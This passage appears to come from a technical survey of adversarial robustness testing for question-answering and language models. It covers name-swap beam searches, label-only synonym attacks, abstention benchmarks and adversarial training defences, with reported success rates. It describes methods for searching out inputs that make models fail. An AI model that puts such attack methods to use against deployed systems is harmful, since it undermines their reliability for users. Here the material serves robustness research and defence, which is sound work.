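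The success rate was highest where the stated confidence was least informative. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones by confidence was 0.97 on SST-2 but only 0.66 on StrategyQA (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Llama 3 also answered only 60% of the StrategyQA questions correctly, when guessing would get about half, so many of its answers were probably easy to change. The comparison with SSPAttack on the same questions is better evidence than the success rate that the scores helped.

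Stated confidence is also a weaker guide than the probabilities of the possible answers. Those probabilities add up to one, so if the top answer keeps losing probability, another must eventually overtake it. Stated confidence has no such link to the alternatives, so a model can go from "90% sure" to "50% sure" without changing its answer. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, make this point about their own attacks, which try to lower stated confidence. They also found that small prompt changes, such as typing errors and synonyms, could lower it. A drop after a name swap may therefore be a reaction to the unusual wording, and a search that follows it may get no closer to a wrong answer.

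Neither study replaced names in questions. Before using the model's stated confidence to guide a name search, a tester could run a few hundred random edits and check whether those that lowered the confidence led to more wrong answers after a second substitution than the other edits did.

### Label-only methods from 2026

Three methods published in 2026 use only the model's answer. All three replace words with synonyms and were designed for text classification, where the tester can detect a changed label by comparing two strings.

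*PivotAttack* (2026) uses part of its budget to find the words that hold a prediction in place. It leaves a small set of words untouched, changes others at random, and counts how often the label stays the same. If the label nearly always stays the same, the untouched words are probably the ones that matter. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", it first picks "great" and then adds "character". A multi-armed bandit algorithm, which searches for the best of several uncertain options, chooses which set of words to test next. The program then replaces the words it has found.

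Each query returns only a label, but the program can rank sets of words by the share of labels that stay unchanged. It extends only the best set at each step. According to the paper, beam search might find better sets but would need more queries.

With 100 queries per text, *PivotAttack* succeeded on 47.5% of film reviews against BERT, and the next best method on 41.3%. Choosing the words at random lowered its success against an older neural network from 50.6% to 46%, so finding the right words added about five points. The paper also reports results for budgets from 50 to 500 queries, and for textual entailment, where it led by only 25.8% to 25.5% on one dataset. There is little for this method to find in a question with two names, so most of the budget would be better used on replacements.

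*LBA* (2026) works in the opposite direction. It replaces words at random until the label changes, then uses the rest of the budget to make the edited text more fluent and closer to the original. At each step, it proposes a new synonym in one of the changed positions. It accepts the proposal with a probability based on the quality of the text and how often changes in that position have flipped the label before. It queries the model only about accepted proposals, so it can discard poor ones without using any queries.

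The budgets ranged from 50 queries for short film reviews to 1,000 for long ones. *LBA* had the same success rate as the other label-only methods in the comparison, because they all started from the same random edits, but it changed fewer words. With 50 queries on short reviews, it changed 14.0% of the words, compared with 21.6% for the next best method. Even so, GPT-4o gave only 66.2% of those edited reviews their original label, compared with 91.5% of the unedited ones, so some of the "successes" had probably changed the meaning of the review.

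Shrinking an edit is useful for names. If replacing three names in a question makes the model fail, the tester can put the original names back one at a time, keeping each restoration if the model still fails. This takes three extra queries and shows which replacements were necessary.

In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) combined existing attacks. Their program runs three attacks in a fixed order on the same original text. The attacks share a budget of 1,000 queries, and each can use whatever the earlier ones left. Different attacks tend to succeed on different texts, so a later attack can work where an earlier one failed. Chen and colleagues chose the order once, by trying candidate chains on 100 film reviews, and reused it for every other dataset and model. Testing one chain takes up to 100,000 queries, which don't count towards the 1,000.

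Success rates cover only texts that the model originally classified correctly. Against a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5, a language model from Alibaba, the chain succeeded on 42.0% of SST-2 sentences and the best single attack on 37.5%. The lead was smaller on a set of questions from Yahoo, where the chain succeeded on 56.5% and the best single attack on 55.8%.

A chain of the three individually strongest attacks reached 49.5% on the Yahoo questions, which is strange because its first attack alone had scored 55.8% with the same budget. Small differences between these methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better. Chen and colleagues' idea still suits name replacement, because near and distant names seem to succeed for different reasons. A tester with eight queries could try a few names of each kind and then draw the rest at random, though nobody seems to have tested this.

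LimeAttack, one of the seven attacks available to *OASIS*, uses beam search with labels alone. It estimates each word's importance from a simple local model of the classifier's behaviour. Beam search is therefore possible under hard-label access if the tester has enough queries to build a substitute for the missing scores.

### Answers that vary between runs

Many language models generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A search that stops at the first changed answer can easily mistake this variation for the effect of an edit. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time and none of the edits affects that rate. Eight queries will still produce at least one wrong answer 57% of the time, because 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57. With 100 queries, even a model that is right 99% of the time will give at least one wrong answer in 63% of searches.

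Xian and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness in the model's answers, to zero, and Formento and colleagues set it close to zero. This removes most of the variation, but people may use the model at a different temperature from the one tested.

Running every edit five times would turn a budget of 8 edits into 40 queries. Repeating only the edits that produce a wrong answer, as Hu and colleagues did, takes fewer queries. In the example where the model is 90% accurate and the edits have no effect, a tester who tried all eight would expect to use about 12 queries in total. If a success requires at least three wrong answers in five fresh runs, fewer than 1% of such searches will end in a false success.

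The check also rejects some real effects. An edit that raises the chance of a wrong answer from 10% to 60% has only a 41% chance of producing a wrong answer on the first run and again in the repeats. To catch such edits, a tester needs to run each one more times, and should run the original question equally often for comparison.

Another option, which Obadinma and Zhu describe, is to sample several responses, take the most common answer as the model's answer, and average the stated confidences. The search can then use that answer as f(x), but each evaluation requires several queries.

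Repeated runs can even restore the ranking that beam search needs, because the share of runs that return an answer estimates that answer's probability. However, this estimate can take many runs. In the treaty example, the two edits the beam kept had probabilities of 0.78 and 0.71. If the model sampled its answers with those probabilities, the tester would need about 300 runs of each edit for the gap between them to exceed two standard errors. With access to the probabilities, one run of each would be enough.

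## What a success rate says about the model

Welbl and colleagues' largest search succeeded on 54.7% of SQuAD2.0 questions. This figure depends on which questions the researchers counted, what they accepted as a success, how many edits the search could try and how many of the successful edits were valid. It therefore doesn't mean BERT ignores the names in more than half of the questions people ask it.

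### Reading a reported rate

The search skipped questions to which BERT returned NoAnswer but kept those BERT answered wrongly, including unanswerable ones. BERT answered 24% of the unanswerable questions in the evaluation set. Judging by its published scores, these made up about a fifth of the questions eligible for the search.

If the passage can't answer the original question, replacing a name usually leaves the correct response as NoAnswer. When BERT gives the same wrong answer before and after such an edit, it is repeating an old mistake, and the edit doesn't meet the condition that c(x′) ≠ c(x). The validity check would not remove these cases, because it accepted any well-formed edited question that the passage could not answer.

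*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* counts only the questions that the model first answered correctly, to separate the errors an attack causes from those the model would have made anyway. Two studies with different denominators can report quite different success rates for the same model.

The denominator may also include questions with no name to replace, where the search can't succeed. Welbl and colleagues do not say whether they counted these. If they did, the rate for questions that contain names is higher than 54.7%.

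A larger search budget raises the success rate, while the success condition lowers it by excluding cases where BERT kept its answer with slightly less confidence. Stated in full, the result is that a search of up to 6,656 evaluations found an edit that raised the probability of BERT's answer for 54.7% of the SQuAD2.0 questions it answered, and about 84% of a sample of these successful edits were valid.

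### Correcting for invalid edits

Multiplying the two percentages (0.547 × 0.84 ≈ 0.46) gives a rough corrected estimate that the search found a valid edit for about 46% of questions. Sampling error in the 84% alone gives this estimate a range of about 42% to 49%.

The estimate may be too low, because it treats every question with an invalid edit as if it had no valid one. The search stopped at the first successful edit, but the same question often had several. If half of the questions with an invalid edit also had a valid one, the corrected rate would be about 50%. The estimate could also be too high, since the validity labels were generous and some of the original questions were already unanswerable.

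The correction could be larger for a model with fewer real failures. The same search succeeded on 34.5% of questions with RoBERTa. If it produced invalid edits on 8.8% of all questions, as it did with BERT, a quarter of its successes would be invalid and the corrected rate would be 26%, compared with 29% if 84% of its successes were valid.

### Which questions failed

BERT was less confident about the vulnerable questions before any edit (72.9% on average, against 83.8% for the rest), and it was also less accurate on them. Its exact-match score was 56.4% on vulnerable questions and 73.0% on the whole dataset.

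The accuracy comparison probably exaggerates how much harder the vulnerable questions were. The 73.0% includes unanswerable questions that BERT correctly declined, and the search skipped those. BERT's published scores imply that it was right on 57% to 70% of the questions it answered, depending on how many answerable ones it declined by mistake. The vulnerable questions may therefore have been anywhere from barely harder to 13 points harder than the average question in the search. The same figures imply that the search succeeded on roughly 44% to 54% of the questions BERT had answered correctly.

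Questions beginning with "what" were more resistant. They made up 42.1% of the vulnerable questions and 56.4% of the others. If those shares come from the largest search, it succeeded on about 47% of "what" questions and 62% of other questions. Welbl and colleagues suggest that "where" limits the answer to a place, which may be enough for the model to pick an answer without using the rest of the question. "What" narrows the answer less, so the model has to use more of the wording.

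Place names were especially error-prone, but vulnerable and resistant questions otherwise contained similar types of name. Welbl and colleagues point out that older word representations put countries close together, which could make them hard to tell apart. Another possible reason is that when a whole passage is about one place, a model can often find the answer without reading the place name in the question. This may be why BERT answered Chinatown when asked which ethnic neighbourhood in Fresno had mainly Japanese residents in 1940, and gave the same answer when the search replaced Fresno with Kilbride.

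Vulnerable questions were also slightly longer, averaging 12.3 tokens against 11.1, perhaps because longer questions contain more names to replace. The study did not separate the effects of length, question type and confidence, so it can't establish which of them made a question vulnerable.

### What BERT and RoBERTa had in common

BERT was vulnerable on 90.7% of the questions on which RoBERTa was vulnerable. If the two models had failed independently, this figure would have been close to BERT's overall rate of 54.7%. Assuming that both models were tested on much the same questions, it follows that BERT was vulnerable on only about 36% of the questions that RoBERTa withstood.

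RoBERTa and BERT were mostly vulnerable to edits of the same questions, but the names that worked differed. When Welbl and colleagues gave BERT the edited questions that had succeeded against RoBERTa, only 17.5% also raised the probability of BERT's original answer.

This pattern would arise if both models largely ignored a name in certain questions. Many replacements would then leave the answer unchanged, but small differences between the models would determine which ones raised its probability. BERT may have kept its answer on many more than 17.5% of the transferred edits, with a slightly lower probability. Judging whether 17.5% is low would also require the success rate of random names on the same questions, which the study does not report.

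The overlap could also arise because both models were trained on the same SQuAD2.0 questions and learned the same shortcuts. Some questions may also contain a name that doesn't affect the correct answer, and any sensible model would look vulnerable on those. BERT and RoBERTa are so closely related that their overlap is poor evidence about other models.

Specific edits that fool one model often don't fool another, so a fixed list of questions that fooled one model could make the next model look safer than it is. Testers have to run the search again for each model, although the questions that fooled earlier models are a good place to start.

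### Whether small increases matter

The attack counts as a success because BERT should not have kept San Mateo as its answer after the edit. This holds even though a rise in probability from 0.98 to 0.99 makes no practical difference.

The criticism does affect what a success can establish. If a name has little effect on a model's answer, replacing it will probably raise or lower the answer's probability slightly, and a search that tries dozens of names will almost always find one that raises it. The strict condition is good at finding questions in which a name hardly matters to the model, but it gives little reason to think that "Robert Oppenheimer" in particular misled BERT.

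Testers can report two rates, one for edits that raised the probability and one for edits that left the model's answer unchanged. The second rate is easier to interpret and can be calculated even when a model returns no probabilities.

### Rare failures and common ones

A search that tries thousands of edits may succeed because of one very unusual name. Suppose one model ignores names in a third of its questions, so any replacement fools it there, and no replacement fools it in the rest. Another model uses the names in every question, but one replacement in a thousand fools it. With 6,656 independent draws per question, a search would succeed on 33% of the first model's questions and 99.9% of the second's. A single random replacement, by contrast, would fool the first model 33% of the time and the second 0.1% of the time.

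The search measures worst-case failure, the share of questions for which it finds at least one edit that makes the model fail. Average failure is the share of all edits on which the model fails. Worst-case failure matters more if someone is choosing questions to mislead the model, and average failure if the concern is ordinary mistakes.

The 2020 results suggest that failures were not extremely rare. A search that tried only 32 single replacements per question succeeded on 34% of questions, so at least 1.1% of random replacements must have succeeded on average (0.34 ÷ 32), ignoring sampling error. The average could have been as high as 34% if every name worked on the vulnerable questions and none worked on the others. That range is too wide to estimate how BERT would do on a typical edit.

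A large number of candidates does not guarantee success either. Welbl and colleagues also searched a collection of existing, mostly unrelated questions for ones that raised the probability of BERT's answer, but found few. In one case, BERT answered "What religion were the Normans?" with "Catholic orthodoxy" at a probability of 0.78, and gave the same answer at 0.84 when asked what type of proof system defines IP and AM. Keeping most of the original question seems to matter, which fits the idea that the model relies on the remaining words.

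A random-edit baseline would measure average failure directly:

1. Choose 500 questions that the model answers correctly, and make 20 random single-name replacements in each.
2. Run the model on all 10,000 edited questions, without stopping early or selecting the best edits.
3. Record how often it keeps its answer, how often the answer's probability rises, and how often it declines to answer.
4. Have people check a random sample of the edits, including ones on which the model did well.
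5. Replace some names with aliases as a control, since the model should keep its answer to those.

Testing 20 edits of each of 500 questions takes fewer evaluations than two full searches at the largest published setting. The 95% margin of error is at most about 4.4 percentage points, even if all 20 edits of a question always give the same result. The checked sample also gives a validity rate unaffected by the search.

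Random name replacements only approximate the mistakes users make. A user is more likely to confuse two similar treaties than to replace a fort with a physicist. Testing a separate sample of plausible mix-ups would show whether they are harder for the model to detect than random replacements.

### Models with no way to decline

Models had no way to decline to answer on SQuAD1.1, which is a good reason to disregard the 70% success rate there. This objection is weaker for SQuAD2.0 and NewsQA, where the models learned to return NoAnswer and still failed.

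Chat models can decline in words, but whether they do depends partly on the prompt. Kamiński and colleagues found that a one-line instruction to abstain worked better on single questions than a filter based on the model's internal activations. *AbstentionBench* reports that a carefully written system prompt increased abstention but did not solve the problem. Testers should therefore run the edited questions both with and without an explicit option to decline. They should also include the unedited questions, because a model that declines everything would pass a test that used only edited ones.

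### Where current language models stand

No published study seems to have run this beam search over names on a language model from 2025 or 2026. The nearest evidence comes from random edits. In *IRB*, Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 questions from recent Wikipedia articles and the sources they cite. About 200 contained a deliberate error in a person's surname, a country, a date or a quantity. One asks which geological formation in Peru contains fossils of a certain species, but the formation is not in Peru.

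The models received five retrieved documents and a prompt encouraging them to reply "I don't know" or "False premise question" where appropriate. The table compares how often they identified the false premise with how often they correctly answered ordinary questions requiring one step of reasoning.

| Model | False premise identified | Ordinary questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.5% | 83.5% |
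| GPT-5 mini | 35.0% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.8% | 78.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.5% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8% | 82.5% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were almost equally accurate on ordinary questions, so that accuracy was a very poor predictor of whether a model would notice a changed detail. Failed retrieval explains only part of the problem. On questions where GPT-5 had missed the false premise without documents, it identified the premise as false 46.3% of the time when it had the right ones. DeepSeek-R1's score overstates its ability to detect false premises because it tended to label any question as having one.

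These rates don't measure undersensitivity, because a model that replied "I don't know" did not get credit for identifying the false premise, and Do and colleagues did not report how often models gave the answer to the original question. A model might also have treated the wrong country as a slip and answered the question the user seemed to mean. Human checkers approved 94.5% of a sample of 200 questions, but the sample covered the whole benchmark, so the approval rate for edited questions could be lower.

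Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) used a cleaner paired design in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*. They replaced real names with fictional ones of the same type, turning "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" into a question about an invented novel, "Starlight Reverie". The main model, Qwen3-4B, was given no passage to read and was supposed to abstain on the fictional version. The researchers could make it abstain more or less often by adding or subtracting a particular pattern in its internal activations. Their method could be adapted to study why a model keeps its answer after a name swap, but they did not measure that.

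*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) also tested undersensitivity, in this case by changing key words in 50 coding problems, such as "max" to "min", and checking whether the models' programs still passed the tests for the original problem. About 46% of the programs from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed. Some of the other 54% were probably just wrong, so that figure is a generous estimate of how often the models adapted. The 46% was partly due to the function's name, which still described the original task. When the researchers hid the name, the share fell to 34%. Three models advertised for reasoning, which the researchers tested only with the name hidden, were no more sensitive to these changes.

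#### Answering when they should abstain

A larger body of work tests whether models decline unanswerable questions, without searching for names that fool them. *AbstentionBench* tested 20 models from the period of GPT-4o and o1 on 20 datasets, including SQuAD2.0. Larger models were barely better at abstaining, and extra training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. In Do and colleagues' results, by contrast, GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4.1, but those two models differ in much more than reasoning, so it remains unclear how reasoning affects the way models handle name swaps.

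*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) started with questions that the leading models in the study could answer, then introduced contradictions, false premises, missing facts and other faults into the questions or passages. A human expert judged 93.1% of the sampled single-passage edits valid. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, refused correctly on 73.0% of the single-passage items that called for refusal. With several passages, DeepSeek-R1 scored best, at 47.4%.

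Some of Claude's errors on the other 27% were refusals, because Muhamed and colleagues required a model to give the right reason for refusing. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. It would probably look very robust in a name-swap test that left out unedited questions.

Other studies show that the kind of missing information matters. *Wrong with Confidence* removed the subject from questions, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the models gave an answer instead of a clarifying question, their error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. Only 5.7% of those answers mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption about who was meant. After a name swap, the question still names somebody, so the model has to detect a mismatch with the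 passage instead.

That mismatch may be harder to notice than missing evidence. Setiawan told three small models to abstain if the passages were insufficient. They answered at most 3% of questions when the passages lacked the answer, but 41.6% when one passage contained a wrong name in place of the correct answer. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name. Swapping a name in the question also leaves something in the passage that looks like an answer. But a model can find that mismatch by comparing the question with the passage, whereas Setiawan's models would have needed outside knowledge to spot the error.

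*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that some reasoning models also fail to abstain from problems that they have recognised internally as having no solution. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) could usually tell from the activations of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B whether a passage answered a question. They examined cases that their detector got wrong and found that 26% were mislabelled in the dataset. Faulty labels could distort a name-swap test in the same way, especially for a strong model that makes few real mistakes.

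Given these studies, a name search would probably still succeed against many recent models. GPT-5 failed to identify about half of the false premises in Do and colleagues' test, where each question contained one error that had not been selected by a search. A search could try hundreds of names and keep the most effective. How much higher its success rate would be depends on whether the failures are spread across most questions or concentrated in a few, and a test with one edit per question cannot show which is true.

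## Training on the edits and testing again

After finding edits that fooled a model, Welbl and colleagues trained the model on similar edits in two ways and then ran the beam search again. Both kinds of training made the search far less successful, though larger searches still found many failures.

### The two defences

**Data augmentation** randomly replaces names in training questions and labels the edited questions NoAnswer, whether or not they fool the model. **Adversarial training** runs the search against the current model and adds only the edits that fool it, also labelled NoAnswer.

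Both methods minimise the same combined loss:

L_total = L(Ω) + λ · L(Ω′)

Ω is the ordinary training data and Ω′ is the set of edited questions. L is the usual training loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the labelled answers. The weight λ sets how much the edited questions count. Welbl and colleagues tried eight values of λ between 0 and 2 on development data, and 0.25 worked best for both defences. They kept updating Ω′ during training, so the edits found by search always targeted the latest version of the model.

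The training search used η = 32 and ρ = 1, so it tried at most 32 edits per question, compared with up to 6,656 in the largest test. It was presumably kept this small because it had to run so often. With only one step, the search amounts to random sampling, so the two defences differ mainly in whether an edit has to fool the model before it enters the training data.

### Error rates after training

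The test questions came from articles that the models had not seen in training, but the replacement names came from the same pool. The table gives the share of questions on which the search succeeded.

| Model and defence | η = 32 | η = 64 | η = 128 | η = 256 | Rise from 32 to 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0, none | 44.0% | 50.3% | 52.7% | 54.7% | 1.2 times |
| SQuAD2.0, augmentation | 4.5% | 9.1% | 11.9% | 18.9% | 4.2 times |
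| SQuAD2.0, adversarial training | 11.0% | 15.9% | 22.8% | 28.3% | 2.6 times |
| NewsQA, none | 34.2% | 34.7% | 36.4% | 37.3% | 1.1 times |
| NewsQA, augmentation | 7.1% | 11.6% | 17.5% | 20.8% | 2.9 times |
| NewsQA, adversarial training | 20.1% | 24.1% | 26.9% | 29.1% | 1.4 times |

Testing with a small search budget makes the defended models look more robust than they are, especially the augmented one. On SQuAD2.0, augmentation appears to remove 90% of the errors at η = 32, but it removes only 65% at η = 256. For adversarial training, the figures are 75% and 48%.

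A likely reason is that training made successful names rarer on many questions without eliminating them. If one name in 2,000 still works for a question, 32 draws will find it 1.6% of the time and 256 draws 12% of the time. By contrast, a small search could already find most of the undefended model's failures. On SQuAD2.0, the last doubling of η raised the augmented model's error rate by seven points, more than either earlier doubling, so a larger search would probably have raised it further.

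Invalid edits accounted for about 16% of the successes against the undefended model, or 8.8% of all the questions tested. If just as many succeeded after augmentation, they would make up nearly half of the remaining 18.9%. Training probably stopped some of them from succeeding, since such edits were also labelled NoAnswer in the training data. But Welbl and colleagues inspected only edits that had fooled the undefended model, so the share of real failures in the defended models' results is unknown.

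### The cost in correct answers

Overall accuracy hardly changed on SQuAD2.0, but the overall figure conceals a trade between the two kinds of question. The table gives exact-match scores.

| Model and defence | Answerable | Unanswerable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0, none | 70.1% | 76.0% | 73.0% |
| SQuAD2.0, augmentation | 66.1% | 80.7% | 73.4% |
| SQuAD2.0, adversarial training | 69.0% | 77.1% | 73.0% |
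| NewsQA, none | 41.6% | 61.6% | 45.7% |
| NewsQA, augmentation | 41.5% | 62.1% | 45.8% |
| NewsQA, adversarial training | 39.0% | 67.1% | 44.8% |

On SQuAD2.0, augmentation lowered accuracy by 4.0 points on answerable questions and raised it by 4.7 on unanswerable ones. The overall score rose because the evaluation set contains about equal numbers of each. Given these changes, augmentation raises overall accuracy only if more than 46% of questions are unanswerable. If one in ten were unanswerable, augmentation would lower overall accuracy from 70.7% to 67.6%. On NewsQA, augmentation lost almost no accuracy on answerable questions, while adversarial training gave up more there in exchange for accuracy on unanswerable ones.

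A model that declines to answer more often will also look less undersensitive, because it keeps fewer answers of any kind. Welbl and colleagues could have controlled for this by making the undefended model decline more often, until it too answered only 66.1% of the answerable questions correctly, and then running the search on it, but they reported no such test.

Recent work on language models suggests that the trade-off is avoidable. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on a mixture that included unanswerable questions. The model abstained more reliably than its 3-billion-parameter base model and also answered more of the answerable questions correctly. The training mixture probably matters a lot, since *AbstentionBench* reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made models worse at abstaining.

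However, better abstention on one dataset may not carry over to another. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate component to decide which of Qwen3-14B's answers to release. Compared with a filter based on the model's confidence, it raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. It also beat the filter on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, but always abstaining would have scored better.

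### New names, biased data and distracting sentences

To check whether the retrained models had only memorised which names to reject, Welbl and colleagues repeated the search with their second, non-overlapping pool of names. Both defences still lowered the search's success rate at η = 256. On SQuAD2.0, the search succeeded on 51.7% of questions without a defence, 20.7% with augmentation and 23.8% with adversarial training. On NewsQA, the rates were 36.2%, 17.5% and 28.5%.

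The second pool came from Wikipedia through the same tagger, so it tested new names but not a new kind of edit. In both pools, most names would have been absent from the passage, so a model could do well by learning to decline whenever the question contains a name the passage lacks. That rule would fail when a swapped name does appear in the passage, and it would wrongly reject a question that calls a person by an alias, but neither pool tests for these errors.

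Another experiment suggests that augmentation taught the model more than just to decline to answer. Welbl and colleagues trained BERT Base on SQuAD1.1 questions whose passages contained only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single date for a "when" question. A model can answer such a question by finding the date and ignoring the rest of the question. The test passages contained several dates, people or numbers, so this shortcut no longer worked. Every question had an answer, so declining could not improve the score.

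| Answer type | Biased training data | Biased data plus augmentation | Unbiased training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 55.9% | 59.1% | 69.2% |
| Date | 48.9% | 58.4% | 73.2% |
| Number | 38.7% | 48.7% | 69.6% |

Augmentation recovered between a quarter and two-fifths of the exact-match score lost to the biased data. The evidence is strongest for numbers, because their gain was similar (9.7 points) with a different split of the data, taken from earlier work, while the gains for people and dates shrank to 1.4 and 1.0 points.

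Augmentation also helped against Jia and Liang's distracting sentences. On the version that picks the most damaging of several sentences, BERT Large's F1 score rose from 66.0% to 70.3%. On the version that adds one at random, F1 rose from 74.9% to 76.5%, while exact match barely changed. These passages are very different from the training edits, but a model that gives more weight to the names in a question should be better at rejecting a sentence about NBC when the question is about ABC. Welbl and colleagues tested only augmentation on the biased data and the distracting sentences, so neither test compares the two defences.

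### Why random edits beat searched ones

It seems odd that edits chosen because they fool the model teach it less than random ones. Welbl and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may have overfitted to the attack. *Fast is better than free* (2020) describes a precedent in image recognition, where models trained against a quick one-step attack suddenly lost their robustness to a stronger attack, in some settings completely. The paper suggests that the training attacks may have lacked variety. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) defines the problem as overfitting to the weaker attack used in training.

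The training search here was certainly weak, but the results only partly fit this explanation. A model overfitted to a small search should do best against small searches, yet augmentation was also ahead at η = 32, with 4.5% against 11.0%. This comparison is inexact, because the tests probably allowed six steps and the training search only one. Overfitting to particular names also looks unlikely, because on SQuAD2.0 the adversarially trained model did better against the unseen pool than against the familiar one.

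The two models may also have trained on different numbers of edits. When the search found no successful edit for a question, Welbl and colleagues drew another sample from the original data. If they used that sample unedited, the model trained on fewer edits as it improved. Once the search succeeded on only 10% of questions, 90% of the questions in Ω′ would have been unedited, while augmentation supplied an edit every time. If they instead searched the new sample for an edit, the training edits came mainly from vulnerable questions and were less varied. Training on fewer edits would explain why adversarial training changed accuracy so little on SQuAD2.0, but not why it changed accuracy more than augmentation did on NewsQA.

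Searched edits are also more likely than random edits to carry the wrong label. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) reports a related bias when words are replaced with synonyms. Graduate students correctly answered 91.5% of a sample of yes-or-no questions when the passages had random edits, but only 83.5% when a search had chosen the edits to fool a model. The sample contained 100 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

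The same study shows that searched edits can make better training data if the search is strong enough. The table gives robust accuracy, which is the share of examples that the model answered correctly and where neither of two separate attacks changed its answer. IMDB contains film reviews, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about passages.

| Training edits | IMDB | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 50.0% |
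| Eight random edits per example, made in advance | 60.9% | 61.3% |
| One searched edit per example, made in advance | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| Worst of 1,000 random edits, chosen against the current model | 68.5% | 66.0% |
| Searched edit, up to 1,000 evaluations, against the current model | 78.9% | 68.7% |

Welbl and colleagues' adversarial training most resembles the fourth row, but with 32 random edits instead of 1,000. In Ivgi and Berant's experiments, that method beat random edits made in advance, and a proper search did better still. A larger search during training might therefore have reversed the ranking on SQuAD2.0, but it would have needed a lot of compute. On BoolQ, training with the search took 216 times as long as ordinary training, compared with nine times for the eight random edits. The comparison between the two studies is also indirect, because training on synonym swaps teaches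 a model to keep its answer, while training on name swaps teaches it to change its answer.

The 2020 experiment cannot separate these explanations. It tested only one size of training search, and the two defences probably differed in the number and quality of their edits as well as in how the edits were chosen. A fairer comparison would give both defences the same number of valid edits, vary η in the training search, and repeat each run with several random seeds.

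### When NoAnswer is the wrong label

An edit that is valid in a test can carry the wrong label in training, because the passage may still contain an answer to the edited question. If the edit only rewords the question, as when "every year" replaced "annual", the NoAnswer label trains the model to decline a question it should answer. The label is also wrong when the passage contains a different answer to the new question, as with the Japanese release date of *Twilight Princess*, provided that the model can write that answer.

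Ungrammatical and incoherent edits do less direct harm, since declining to answer "Who built the monks?" is reasonable. But they could still teach a model to associate clumsy wording with unanswerable questions, so that it declines clumsily worded questions that do have answers.

Gautam and colleagues added 47,624 name swaps, all labelled unanswerable, to SQuAD2.0's training data. BERT Large's overall F1 rose from 81.2% to 83.6%, but its score on answerable questions fell, as it did with every other method they compared. They suspected that wrong labels, which they estimated affected around 20% of their edits, contributed to the drop, and suggested overfitting to unanswerable questions as another cause. Adding only 5,000 swaps greatly improved performance on unanswerable questions with little loss on answerable ones. RoBERTa Large, which started at 88.8%, did not improve with the full set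 of swaps.

A cautious trainer would start with a few thousand edits, remove those that swap a name for a known alias, and leave out any edit whose new name appears in the passage unless someone has written the correct answer. Adding alias swaps labelled with the original answer may also help keep the model from learning to decline whenever a name is unfamiliar.

There is some evidence for training on both kinds of edit. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They first trained it only to keep its answer when words were replaced with synonyms. This made BERT less oversensitive, and the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 37% to 11%. But it also made BERT more undersensitive, and the success rate of antonym attacks, where the answer should have changed, rose from 57% to 63%. When they trained on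 synonyms and antonyms together, the rates were 26% and 34%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Training on name swaps could cause the opposite problem by making models oversensitive, and Welbl and colleagues did not test their retrained models on aliases.

### How a larger search exposed a trained retriever

The most striking evidence against small tests comes from a different task, in which models called retrievers score passages by their relevance to a query. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) describes an attack that edits an irrelevant passage until the retriever ranks it first. The attack uses beam search to choose among crude edits, which insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.

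To defend a BERT-sized retriever, they trained it on passages with a single edit of this kind and penalised it whenever it scored the edited passage above the original. They then attacked the retriever as it was before and after this training, using a smaller and a larger search.

| | Smaller search | Larger search |
|---|---|---|
| Beams | 8 | 16 |
| Variants per beam | 8 | 16 |
| Maximum steps | 128 | 512 |
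| Maximum candidates scored | 8,192 | 131,072 |
| Success against the original retriever | 72.16% | 99.66% |
| Success against the trained retriever | 9.28% | 78.01% |

The maximum number of candidates is the product of the three settings, and it rises 16-fold from the smaller search to the larger one. Training reduced successful attacks by 87% when measured with the smaller search, but by 22% when measured with the larger one. Even the smaller search's maximum exceeds the 6,656 evaluations in Welbl and colleagues' largest search.

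The training still made the retriever harder to attack. The larger search took an average of 263 steps against the trained retriever and 63 against the original, counting each failure as 512 steps. The number of steps is a useful second measure when a search succeeds almost every time, because the success rate then can't distinguish between models.

We can't use the 78% to predict results for name swaps, because Tamber and colleagues edited long passages, often into gibberish, and their search could make hundreds of changes. A question with two names offers far fewer, and a name search has to keep the question meaningful, so its success rate may level off much sooner. In both studies, the defended model lost far more of its apparent advantage as the search grew.

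Training against one attack also gave little protection against others. Moderate training on character and word edits reduced the success rate of inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage only from 31.2% to 29.5%. Training on inserted text reduced it to 10.2%, but the character and word attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time. Combining methods gave the broadest protection and slightly improved the retriever's ordinary performance.

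### Testing a retrained model

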